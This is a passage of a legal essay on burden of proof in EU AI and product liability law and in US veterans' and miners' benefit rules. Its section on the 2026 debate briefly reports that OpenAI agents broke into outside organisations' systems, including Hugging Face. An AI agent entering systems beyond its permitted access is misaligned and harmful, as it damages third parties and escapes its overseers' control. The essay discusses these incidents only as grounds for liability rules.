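| The data breached the AI Act | Nurse, unless the vendor defied a disclosure order | No presumption of causality |
| The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the rejection | Nurse, in practice | No presumption of causality |
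| The rejection caused her a loss | Nurse | Her claim fails |
| She could prove the causal link herself | Vendor | The presumption applies |
| The breach did not cause the rejection | Vendor | The court treats the link as proved |

The presumption rightly makes the vendor disprove the causal link, since the vendor can rerun its software and the nurse cannot. But a judge who struggles with technical evidence will probably be unable to resolve an earlier question, the quality of the data, and the default outcome on that question still favours the vendor.

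The disclosure rules do not solve this problem, and they create an odd incentive. A vendor whose records clearly show bad data has little to lose under Article 3(5) by defying a disclosure order, because the court will presume only what the records would have proved. A vendor with ambiguous records does better to disclose everything, because doubt about fault works in its favour.

### Why the Commission refused a full reversal

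The Commission decided against also making the vendor disprove fault because a reversed burden would expose providers, operators and users of AI to higher liability risks, which it said "may hamper innovation" and reduce the use of AI. It described rebuttable presumptions as the least interventionist tool available. Countries that already reversed the burden in their own law could keep doing so, because the directive set only a minimum.

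A public consultation from October 2021 to January 2022 drew 233 responses. Most respondents agreed that the burden of proof was a problem and wanted the EU to act. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported easing it and introducing strict liability, under which a defendant pays for damage without proof of fault. They also wanted compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. Businesses, particularly small firms, were more supportive of easing the burden of proof, but they warned against shifting it completely.

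The Commission decided to start with the presumptions and review them five years after national laws had to be in place. The review would consider whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed.

The consultation is weak evidence for this compromise, since respondents chose whether to take part and each group largely preferred the rule that suited it. A representative survey from 2020 is more informative. Among companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so, 43% named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. Even this is not clear evidence against reversing the burden of proof, because a hospital that fears paying for its vendor's mistakes might welcome a rule that made the vendor liable for them.

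The Commission also estimated that its approach would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the EU's AI market in 2025, largely by sparing companies from differing national rules. That is a reason to have a single EU-wide rule, which a full reversal of the burden of proof would also have provided. The explanatory memorandum gives no estimate of how much a reversal would reduce innovation.

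### Objections that the directive went too far

The German think tank cep argued that the presumption of causality already amounted to a reversal of the burden of proof, and doubted that the EU had the legal power to enact it. The presumption does reverse the burden for the link between fault and output, where a vendor that cannot disprove the connection loses, but not for the rest of the claim, as the nurse's case shows.

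Euronews (2025) reported that technology companies' representatives considered liability already covered by the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products and, in Article 10, eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. The revised directive covers many accidents, but it would not help the nurse. The law firm Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability* lists discrimination and purely financial loss among the harms that the AI directive was meant to cover and the product rules do not.

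On 20 May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposed directive by 32 votes to 15 (Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*). It called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the legal affairs committee, which was in charge of the proposal, to recommend rejecting it (European Parliament's *AI liability directive*). The first objection had some merit, because the proposal defined a provider's fault by the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements did not yet apply, so nobody knew how often companies would breach them or how hard a breach would be to prove.

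### Objections that it did too little

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the Commission's two liability proposals a half-hearted approach in *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022). Parliament's legal affairs committee later asked for a further review of the Commission's impact assessment, and Parliament's research service commissioned it from Hacker. His review, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had abridged its cost-benefit analysis, especially for strict liability.

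According to Linklaters, the options he raised included a wider set of presumptions of negligence, a full but rebuttable reversal of the burden of proof, and strict liability with a cap on damages. Providers of systems that the AI Act bans would have had no chance to rebut. Vendors could not have defended themselves just by pointing out that machine learning always makes some mistakes. He also proposed a presumption for failures of human oversight.

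Two of these changes would have helped the nurse a good deal. Hacker would have required claimants who are not the company's competitors to prove only damage and an AI system's involvement before a court ordered disclosure, so the nurse would not have had to show first that her suspicion was plausible. He also wanted companies to make the evidence understandable to consumers and their lawyers. That would help adjudicators too, because a judge who understands the company's documents may not need a default outcome.

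Under a full reversal of the burden of proof, the vendor rather than the claimant would have had to show whether its data met the standard, so the vendor would have lost that issue if the judge still could not follow the experts. Like any default that favours claimants, this would have rewarded them for using experts who were hard to follow and encouraged weak claims, although they would still have had to prove a loss, which is hard for rejected applicants.

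Another study commissioned by Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, July 2025), argued that the presumption was circular. In its example, a partly self-driving car leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. To use the presumption, the parked vehicle's owner must prove that the AI system's output caused the damage. If the "system" is the whole car, this is trivial, and the manufacturer or driver ends up liable for almost anything that happens while the car is in use. If it is only the driving software, the owner must establish whether the software or the driver was steering, and how the two interacted, which is the difficulty the presumption was supposed to remove.

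Bertolini also thought the directive fitted badly with national fault law. Courts normally judge a doctor by everything she knew and could have done. If she used a diagnostic system, the directive would have reduced the question to whether she followed its instructions for use and gave it suitable data. He argued that if a driver broke an ordinary traffic rule while using an AI system, the victim could not rely on the presumption, because the driver had not breached an AI-specific duty. This reading is doubtful, because the European Commission wrote that fault could consist in breaching general duties that apply whether or not anyone uses AI, and gave traffic rules as an example.

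His point about cost is harder to answer. A claimant would have to pay for the disclosure proceedings and for experts to read the results, and would win only a presumption that the defendant could rebut. He expected claimants to turn to easier national rules, much as they had largely avoided the original Product Liability Directive of 1985.

### The strict-liability alternative

Bertolini would remove the fault requirement for high-risk systems. A single operator, whoever controls the system and profits from its use, would pay for the damage it causes. The operator could insure against the risk, include the cost in its prices, and seek reimbursement from others in the supply chain. Disclosure orders and presumptions would become largely unnecessary. Parliament had already asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020.

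Strict liability works well when the adjudicator cannot follow the technical dispute, because it removes most of that dispute. The owner of the parked car would not need to know who or what was steering. The operator and the manufacturer, who are better able to pay experts, could argue about that later. But a careful operator has to pay just as a careless one does. Bertolini accepts this because he sees liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. He found no evidence that product liability had made companies invest more in safety, and attributes that investment to safety regulation and their concern for their reputation.

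The nurse's case is harder for strict liability. A collision is a harm, but a screening system is meant to reject some applicants, and most of the losses it causes are legitimate. If the operator had to compensate everyone it rejected, nobody could use such a system. The law would therefore have to define a wrongful rejection, and the court would again have to ask whether the software had judged her properly. Strict liability would still spare her from proving how the mistake came about.

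Bertolini ranked strict liability first, a clear fault-based rule for high-risk systems second, withdrawing the directive third, and keeping it as it stood last. He thought a weak EU law would leave national rules fragmented and get in the way of a better one. But he warned that withdrawal would lead countries to write their own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering an AI bill.

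### Withdrawal

By then the Commission had already announced that it would withdraw the proposal. According to Baker McKenzie, it did so in its annual work programme on 11 February 2025, citing lack of agreement. The programme was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and reduce burdens on business. At an AI summit in Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised the AI Act for replacing 27 national sets of safety rules with one, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The withdrawal left 27 national liability regimes in place, which the Commission had warned against in 2022.

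Supporters tried to save the idea. The think tank CEPS wanted a directly binding regulation instead (*An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy*, 2025). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of Parliament, accepted the need to cut red tape but argued that abandoning the directive would harm competitiveness and consumers (*Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, 2025). Axel Voss, the German conservative in charge of the proposal in Parliament, and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission asking for an updated version, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

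The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have challenged this in court, but on 3 December its legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly not to. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the centre-right firmly opposed a lawsuit and that progressive members dropped the idea to avoid damaging their case in another lawsuit. Fault-based claims therefore depend on national law, so the nurse's prospects vary with the country in which she applied.

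### The argument over a new law

AI liability came up again in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said several members of Parliament saw gaps in the law that left people and businesses without full protection when companies' experiments cause harm.

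On 22 October 2026 Parliament debated global AI rules, and the parties that support von der Leyen split over liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted it back. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who had led Parliament's work on a package that delayed a core part of the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a different planet.

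The AI Act does little to help victims get compensation. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela, who blamed the directive's withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and pointed to the AI Act and the product rules as partial cover. But the European Commission wrote in 2022 that such safety requirements do not give "individual relief" to people harmed by AI. Benifei made the same objection in October, saying that a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone and that victims still have to prove fault and causation.

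Van Sparrentak's charger is a good comparison for the break-ins. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered has clearly been wronged, and strict liability would let it recover its losses without explaining why the agent did it. The company might still need the developer's logs to prove whose agent it was, so a disclosure rule like Article 3 would remain useful. The charger is a worse comparison for software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers, where people disagree about whether anything went wrong.

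Some support for new rules comes from outside the left. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In the debate, Voss called for international inspections and liability requirements. In November the liberal group in Parliament held a seminar on harm to children from chatbots (Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026)). The Commission has apparently not made a new proposal.

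## The 2024 Product Liability Directive and technically complex cases

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, contains the product rules that Síkela mentioned as partial cover. It applies to products that companies first place on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Because the old law covers only products marketed before 9 December, neither law would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

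The claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless. A manufacturer is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. Devices sold before the directive applies stay under the 1985 rules unless an update changes them so substantially that the law treats them as new.

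### A pump, a seizure and five presumptions

Suppose a man with diabetes wears an insulin pump whose software sets each dose using readings from a glucose sensor. Two weeks after an update, his blood sugar drops dangerously during the night. He has a seizure and breaks his shoulder. He thinks the new software gave him too much insulin. The manufacturer thinks he exercised that evening without entering it into the pump.

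Under Article 10(1), the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link to the standard that national courts normally apply. If no other rule helped, the claimant would lose any dispute about the software that the court could not resolve.

Under Article 9, once he has presented enough to make his claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as dosing logs and other users' complaints, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. According to the legislators' preamble, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the manufacturer may have to compile new documents from its records. The court can also require it to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, much as Hacker wanted for AI claims. The manufacturer can request evidence too,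 such as the data from his fitness watch. The Directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit and by third parties to national law.

If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it should, Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. Like the presumption of fault in the withdrawn AI proposal, this gives a company little reason to disclose records that would prove the defect anyway.

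Article 10(2)(b) applies the same presumption if the claimant shows that the pump breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The legislators meant this to cover products that lack a legally required logging function. If the pump should have recorded each dose and did not, the manufacturer would therefore bear the risk that the court cannot tell whether the pump was defective. Porat and Stein argue for a similar result when someone carelessly damages evidence, but the Directive does not require the court to find carelessness.

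Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, finds a contradiction in this rule. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10 the court only presumes that it is. A manufacturer can rebut a presumption by showing that the pump was safe despite the breach, but could not do so if the breach were itself the defect. Wagner expects that the European Court of Justice will have to settle the matter.

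Under Article 10(2)(c), the court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. The legislators' example is a glass bottle that explodes. An insulin pump that delivers a week's dose in a minute would qualify, but one that delivers 15% too much overnight would not. The software errors that end up in court are more likely to be like the overnight overdose.

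Under Article 10(3), once the pump is shown to be defective, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect, judging mainly by similar cases. Low blood sugar is the typical result of too much insulin, so this should help the claimant. It would help less with a new kind of software that has no similar cases yet. The rule is also awkward to apply when the defect itself is presumed. If the manufacturer withheld its logs, the court presumes *some* defect, but it needs to know which one to decide what damage is typical.

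Under Article 10(4), the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are "likely" but, despite disclosure, faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant has to argue that these difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the software works. The manufacturer can dispute that the difficulties exist, and under Article 10(5) it can rebut any presumption in the article.

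### What "likely" adds

The Directive does not define "likely", and the word's effect depends on the standard of proof a court normally applies. German judges must be convinced to a degree that silences doubt without necessarily excluding it. Irish judges, like English ones, ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. The table uses 90% for the German standard, although German courts do not use a figure.

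| Meaning of "likely" | Court that normally wants about 90% | Court that normally wants just over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | The bar falls from 90% to just over 50% | The bar stays where it was |
| A real possibility, say 30% | The bar falls from 90% to 30% | The bar falls from just over 50% to 30% |

Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the pump was defective. In Germany the man would normally lose on that point, but under Article 10(4) he would win it unless the manufacturer rebutted the presumption. In Ireland he would win it without the presumption. At 40%, he would need the more generous meaning of "likely" to win the point in either country.

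In legal English, "likely" can mean less than "more probable than not". In 1996 the House of Lords, interpreting a child protection law, took it to mean a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore. Article 11(1)(c) of the Directive uses "probable" instead, letting a manufacturer avoid liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A lawyer could infer that "likely" demands less, but "probable" was already in the 1985 Directive, so the difference may be accidental. On Kaplan's formula, a 30% threshold makes sense only if rejecting a sound claim does more than twice the harm of wrongly holding a manufacturer liable. Some people would accept that ratio for serious injuries, since manufacturers can insure.

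The preamble supports the stricter meaning. The legislators were worried about national standards that require "a high degree of probability", and they wanted to help claimants without reversing the burden of proof. If the stricter meaning is correct, Article 10(4) mostly gives German claimants in complex cases the standard of proof that Irish claimants have always had.

The presumption might still help an Irish claimant who would otherwise lose an unresolved dispute. If a court weighed all the evidence at once to decide whether a defect was likely, the right to rebut in Article 10(5) would have almost no use, because a manufacturer that showed the pump was probably sound would already have prevented the presumption from arising. The right makes more sense if the court first asks whether the claimant's evidence makes a defect likely, and then whether the manufacturer has disproved it. Suppose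 the claimant's evidence passes the first test, and the manufacturer answers with an analysis of the dosing algorithm that the judge cannot follow. Under this two-step procedure, a judge left without a view must find for the claimant, whereas under the ordinary burden the judge would have to find for the manufacturer.

One argument against this procedure is that Article 10(4) tells courts to take "all the relevant circumstances" into account, and the preamble lets defendants contest every element of the claim. Another is that it could produce strange results in Germany, where a party rebutting a statutory presumption must normally prove the opposite to the same strict standard. A manufacturer could then lose even if the court were 70% sure the pump was sound. German judges could avoid this by weighing the manufacturer's evidence at the start, although the right to rebut would then add little.

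Presuming both the defect and the causal link lowers the standard of proof further than the table suggests. If a defect is 60% likely, and such a defect would be 60% likely to explain the seizure, the chance that a defect caused the injury is 36%. Mr Justice Mostyn refused to reason in this way about the baby's oxygen supply. Article 10(4) expressly allows a court to presume both, so a German claimant could win even when a defect probably did not cause the injury.

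Lawyers who act for manufacturers see a larger change. IADC's *Proposal for a new EU Product Liability Directive*, from an association of defence lawyers, treats the presumptions as a reversal of the burden of proof that can apply even to a company that has disclosed everything. Sweden also regards them as a reversal in practice, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* by the law firm Jones Day. Jones Day warns that makers of complex products will have to prove safety even though the claimant has not proved a defect. This is accurate only if the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The European Justice Forum, a business group, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

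### Evidence a lay judge can weigh

A judge who cannot follow the experts may also be unable to say whether a defect is likely, in which case Article 10(4) does not help the claimant. The claimant then needs evidence the judge can assess without understanding the software. The European Court of Justice considered this type of evidence in *Sanofi Pasteur* (Case C-621/15), decided in June 2017 under the 1985 directive.

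A Frenchman was vaccinated against hepatitis B between December 1998 and July 1999. Symptoms began that August, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. His family relied on the short interval, the lack of any personal or family history of the disease, and the number of similar cases reported after vaccination. The court held that national judges may infer a defect and a causal link from evidence that is serious, specific and consistent. If they accepted only proof from medical research, many injured people would have no real chance of compensation.

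The court also held that national law may not treat the causal link as *always* proved once certain predetermined facts are present, because that would in effect reverse the burden of proof. Judges must stay free to weigh the manufacturer's evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

This limit does not invalidate Article 10, because the EU's legislators have now written presumptions into the law, but it does suggest how courts should apply Article 10(4). A national law could not treat every seizure within a month of an update as likely to have resulted from the update. The main change since 2017 is that courts must now draw the inference once the conditions hold, whereas before they were only allowed to.

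An automatic rule would be a mistake because timing alone is weak evidence that an update caused a seizure. Suppose 50 of the pump's users have a seizure in an ordinary month. About 50 will have one in the month after any update, even a harmless one. If the number rises to 80, the update probably caused about 30 of them, and the chance that it caused any particular one is 30/80, or 38%. If it rises to 120, the chance is 70/120, or 58%. The man with the broken shoulder would therefore meet the stricter meaning of "likely" at 120 but not at 80. The manufacturer holds the complaint records that would show the increase, so Article 9 may matter to him as much as the presumption.

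A manufacturer also has some reason to explain itself clearly, because if its disclosure makes the dosing software easy to understand, it can argue that the claimant no longer faces excessive difficulties. The Post Office had the opposite incentive with Horizon's error log. DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a statement by the German association of chambers of commerce, objected that the disclosure rules would tilt court procedure against companies. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill, estimated that disclosure would cost companies about €26,000 a year in total. That figure is plausible only if courts almost never order disclosure in complicated cases.

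### Defects nobody could have found

Article 11 lists the defences a manufacturer can prove to escape liability for a defective product. The most contested is the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), which requires the manufacturer to prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, regardless of what the company itself knew. The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, so it loses if the court cannot tell whether the defect was discoverable.

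The relevant period includes all the time the product stays under the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates to the pump has to keep up with new research. For the same reason, it cannot avoid liability for a software defect by proving that the defect appeared after the sale.

According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A company would therefore have little support for arguing that its machine-learning system's failures were undiscoverable because nobody can predict everything the system will do. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer has succeeded with the defence that a defect was undiscoverable. One reason is that German courts do not allow this defence for faults in the production of a single item.

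### People the Directive does not help

Only natural persons can claim, so the companies whose systems AI agents broke into cannot. Article 6 covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the person does not use professionally. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. Financial loss counts if it follows from damage that is covered, as when the man with the pump cannot work. Invasion of privacy, discrimination and pure financial loss do not give rise to a claim by themselves. The last two are the harms in the Brazilian-trained nurse's case.

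ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand. They are liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money that an agent loses. Wagner criticises the exclusion of business property. In Wagner's example, a faulty product causes a crash, and the owner of a private car can claim under the Directive, but the owner of a van used only for deliveries has to prove fault under ordinary German law.

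Wagner also thinks that bad advice from a chatbot falls outside the directive, even if it makes someone ill, because the preamble states that information is not a product. The European Court of Justice reached that result in 2021 for a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot's advice, unlike a newspaper column, is the output of software, which is a product and can cause damage by running. Wagner supports the exclusion because the concept of a defect is poorly suited to balancing free expression against other rights.

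### Which countries were ready

Member states had to pass national laws by 9 December 2026. Hungary did so in December 2025. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October 2026, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software error justifies damages. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

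In other countries, laws were still in draft or delayed in June. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, listed 13 countries without significant progress, including France, Spain, Belgium and Greece. It also listed Poland and Lithuania, although Jones Day reported that both had published drafts. Some of these countries may have passed laws since. Bulgaria, for example, planned to do so in November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

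A directive does not bind private companies until a country puts it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a person injured by new software would have to rely on the old rules, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible, or try to sue the state for the delay.

Article 3 forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than the Directive's unless the Directive allows it. The Directive lets them keep existing laws that exclude the development-risk defence, and it lets them exclude the defence for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies this. The drafts and laws also differ on other points.

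| Country | Stage | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Law adopted | Complexity presumption needs "exceptionally difficult" proof and a "plausible" case; limits the development-risk defence for medicines |
| Germany | Law adopted | Government bill kept close to the Directive; no development-risk defence for genetically modified products |
| Finland | Draft, February 2026 | Drops "excessive" from the difficulties a claimant must face; no development-risk defence |
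| Sweden | Draft, with a bill expected in autumn 2026 | Drops "excessive"; seems to allow the obvious-malfunction presumption even if the parties dispute the malfunction |
| Denmark | Draft, January 2026 | Keeps a rule that distributors must disprove negligence |
| Lithuania | Draft, by June 2026 | Psychological harm need not be "medically recognised" |

The wording of the complexity presumption matters most for unresolved disputes. In Sweden and Finland, a claimant might need to show only that proof is difficult, which is true of nearly every case about software. Hungary's version, as Wolf Theiss summarises it in English, appears to require greater difficulty but only a plausible case, which may be improbable. If Hungarian judges read it literally, a claimant could win with a 30% likelihood of being right, which the Directive allows only if "likely" means a real possibility. The European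 Court of Justice will have to decide what "likely" means once a national court refers a case to it.

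## Schemes that give ties to the affected person: veterans, miners and platform users

When the evidence on a point in a US veteran's claim for a service-related disability is roughly even, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) must decide the point for the veteran. This is a lower standard than the one for a European who blames a product for an injury, who must at least show that a defect is "likely". The US Department of Labor treated sick miners in a similar way to veterans until the Supreme Court stopped it in 1994. In the EU, some bodies that hear complaints about social media platforms now rule for the user when the platform does not hand over the disputed post.

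### The veteran's benefit of the doubt

Under section 5107 of title 38 of the U.S. Code, a veteran must present and support a claim. The VA must then weigh all the evidence and "give the benefit of the doubt to the claimant" if the evidence for and against is in "approximate balance" on any issue that matters to the outcome. The policy dates from the years after the Civil War, and Congress made it law in 1988.

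Unlike in a lawsuit, nobody appears against the veteran, no time limit applies to claims, and the VA must help gather the evidence. The VA also weighs the evidence and pays successful claims. A veteran who loses at a regional office can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which is also part of the VA, and then to a specialist court.

That court first interpreted the rule in *Gilbert v. Derwinski* (1990). Norman Gilbert said he had injured his back in Korea in 1956, when he fell while carrying a machine gun. He first filed a claim in 1971, and his service medical records did not mention an injury. The court ranked the veterans' standard below the ordinary civil standard, which itself ranks below "clear and convincing" evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A veteran does not have to show that the claim is more likely true than not, which the court compared to the sandlot baseball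 rule that "the tie goes to the runner".

The court also held that the benefit of the doubt applies only after all the evidence is in, and that a veteran must still bring a believable claim. It sent Gilbert's case back because the Board had refused him the benefit of the doubt without explaining why. In April 1991 the Board refused him again in a fuller decision, and the U.S. Court of Veterans Appeals found no error in it.

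The rule is less generous than it sounds. The VA does not use figures, but if "approximate balance" covers every claim with a 45% to 55% chance of being right, the VA would grant claims from 45% upwards. Kaplan's formula gives this threshold if wrongly denying a claim does about 1.2 times as much harm as wrongly granting one. The threshold in the earlier benefits example was only 23%.

### How close is "nearly equal"?

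Joe Lynch, a former Marine, had post-traumatic stress disorder, which the VA rated as 30% disabling. Two private clinicians described more severe impairment than two VA examiners did. The Board sided with the VA examiners because Lynch's own account of his symptoms did not support the private findings.

Lynch objected to a 2001 precedent, *Ortiz*, under which a veteran was denied the benefit of the doubt if the preponderance of the evidence was against the claim. He argued that evidence can lean slightly against a veteran and still be nearly balanced, so the word "approximate" in the statute has no effect if 51% against is enough for a refusal.

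In *Lynch v. McDonough* (2021), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dropped the "preponderance" wording as confusing. The veteran now wins if the evidence is "nearly equal", even if it leans slightly against the claim, but not if it "persuasively favors" the other side. Lynch still lost, because the Board of Veterans' Appeals had found the evidence against him persuasive. The court knew of no case in which the old wording had changed the result.

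Judge Reyna, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part because the statute does not contain a persuasion test either. He pointed out that an official who finds a case close but narrowly decides against the veteran does not have to say it was close, so a reviewing court cannot tell whether the official should have applied the rule. Reyna wanted the VA to explain its reasoning in such cases.

### Choosing between two doctors

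Suppose a veteran who breathed smoke from burning waste at a base in Iraq now has scarred lungs. One lung specialist blames the smoke, and another blames a childhood infection. If the official at the Board, who has no medical training, says they cannot tell which specialist is right, the veteran wins.

The official can also look for a difference between the doctors that favors one opinion. If the second specialist read the whole file and the first saw only part of it, the official can give the second opinion more weight, call it persuasive and deny the claim. But if the first specialist treated the man for six years and the second examined him for forty minutes, an official could instead prefer the first opinion and grant the claim. Neither reason shows what scarred his lungs, and an official can find a reason like these in almost any file. Under *Lynch*, a slight preference should still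 leave the evidence nearly equal, so the result depends on whether the official describes the preference as slight or persuasive.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar dispute in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025). Joshua Bufkin served in the Air Force for a few months and claimed seven years later that his service had caused PTSD. A VA doctor who had treated him diagnosed PTSD. The VA ordered a second examination, and that doctor disagreed, as did a third. A fourth thought that Bufkin had PTSD but accepted that other doctors might disagree. The Board found the second report "especially persuasive", partly because the first doctor had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records. It concluded that the evidence was not in approximate balance.

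Bufkin argued that the specialist court should have judged the balance for itself, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Thomas wrote that the VA first weighs each piece of evidence and then decides whether the whole is nearly balanced. He considered both steps mainly factual, so the specialist court may overturn the Board only for clear error. That test is hard to meet, because choosing either of two reasonable views of the evidence is not a clear error.

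Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the second step applied a legal standard to settled facts, which courts usually review without deference. She also pointed out that Congress had amended the law in 2002, after veterans' groups complained that the specialist court was too deferential, and that the majority's reading left the amendment with no real effect. Her argument about the amendment is strong, but her approach would have solved only part of the problem. She agreed with the majority that the Board's view of each doctor should stand unless it was clearly wrong, so an official who wanted to avoid a tie could still do so when assessing the doctors.

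The Board had a sensible reason to discount Bufkin's first doctor, since a doctor needs to know a patient's history to say what caused an illness. An adjudicator who examines the experts' reasons is doing what the English Court of Appeal required in *Stephens v Cannon*, but that work is hard to tell apart from a search for a tie-breaker. The Board's duty to give reasons would help more if officials had to explain why the difference between two doctors bears on the medical question they disagree about. The VA's control over the evidence raises a similar difficulty, because each further examination it orders may supply missing information but may also break a tie that the veteran would have won.

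### The miners' rule and why it fell

Under the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, which covered compensation for coal miners with black lung disease and for dock workers, the claimant won any point on which the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko had worked as a coal miner for 31 years, and the judge who heard his claim relied on the rule to find that he had the disease and that it had totally disabled him. A regulation presumed that mining had caused the disease in anyone who had worked in the mines for at least ten years, so she did not need the rule to decide that point. Michael Santoro injured his back and neck while working at a port, learned within months that he had nerve cancer, and died soon afterwards. His widow claimed that the injury had disabled and killed him, and she won because the evidence was evenly balanced.

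The employers objected that the rule violated section 7(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. The department answered that "burden of proof" meant only the burden of production, which the claimants had met. If it meant the burden of persuasion, claimants would have to lose when the evidence was evenly balanced.

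In *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the employers. Justice O'Connor wrote that nineteenth-century lawyers had used "burden of proof" for both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade, but Massachusetts judges had tried since 1833 to keep it for the duty to persuade. The Supreme Court adopted their usage in 1923, and the main textbooks agreed with it by the 1940s, so she presumed Congress meant the same thing in 1946. She also relied on a 1981 decision that section 7(c) requires proof by a preponderance of the evidence, because a standard of proof makes sense only for a duty to persuade. A footnote in a 1983 case had said the opposite, but she dismissed it as a cursory answer to a question the parties had barely argued. Finally, Congress had passed the Act to make agencies' procedures more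 alike, and the department's reading would have let each agency choose who loses a tie.

Justice Souter, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the department had applied the rule to dock workers for more than fifty years. He relied mainly on the congressional committees that explained section 7(c) in 1945 and 1946. They placed a burden of "coming forward" with evidence on both sides, and both sides cannot carry the burden of persuasion at once. This is good evidence of what the committees meant. O'Connor replied that the committees were mainly concerned with agencies that ignored an applicant's evidence.

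The justices were arguing about the meaning of a phrase, and did not decide whether a sick miner or a mining company ought to bear the risk of a tie. Veterans kept their rule because Congress had written it into a statute, and section 7(c) allows statutory exceptions. The Department of Labor could point only to a vague regulation about giving miners "the benefit of all reasonable doubt". The Court left the presumptions for miners in place. A miner like Ondecko could still rely on his years in the mines to show what caused his illness, but would lose if the medical evidence on whether he was ill was evenly balanced.

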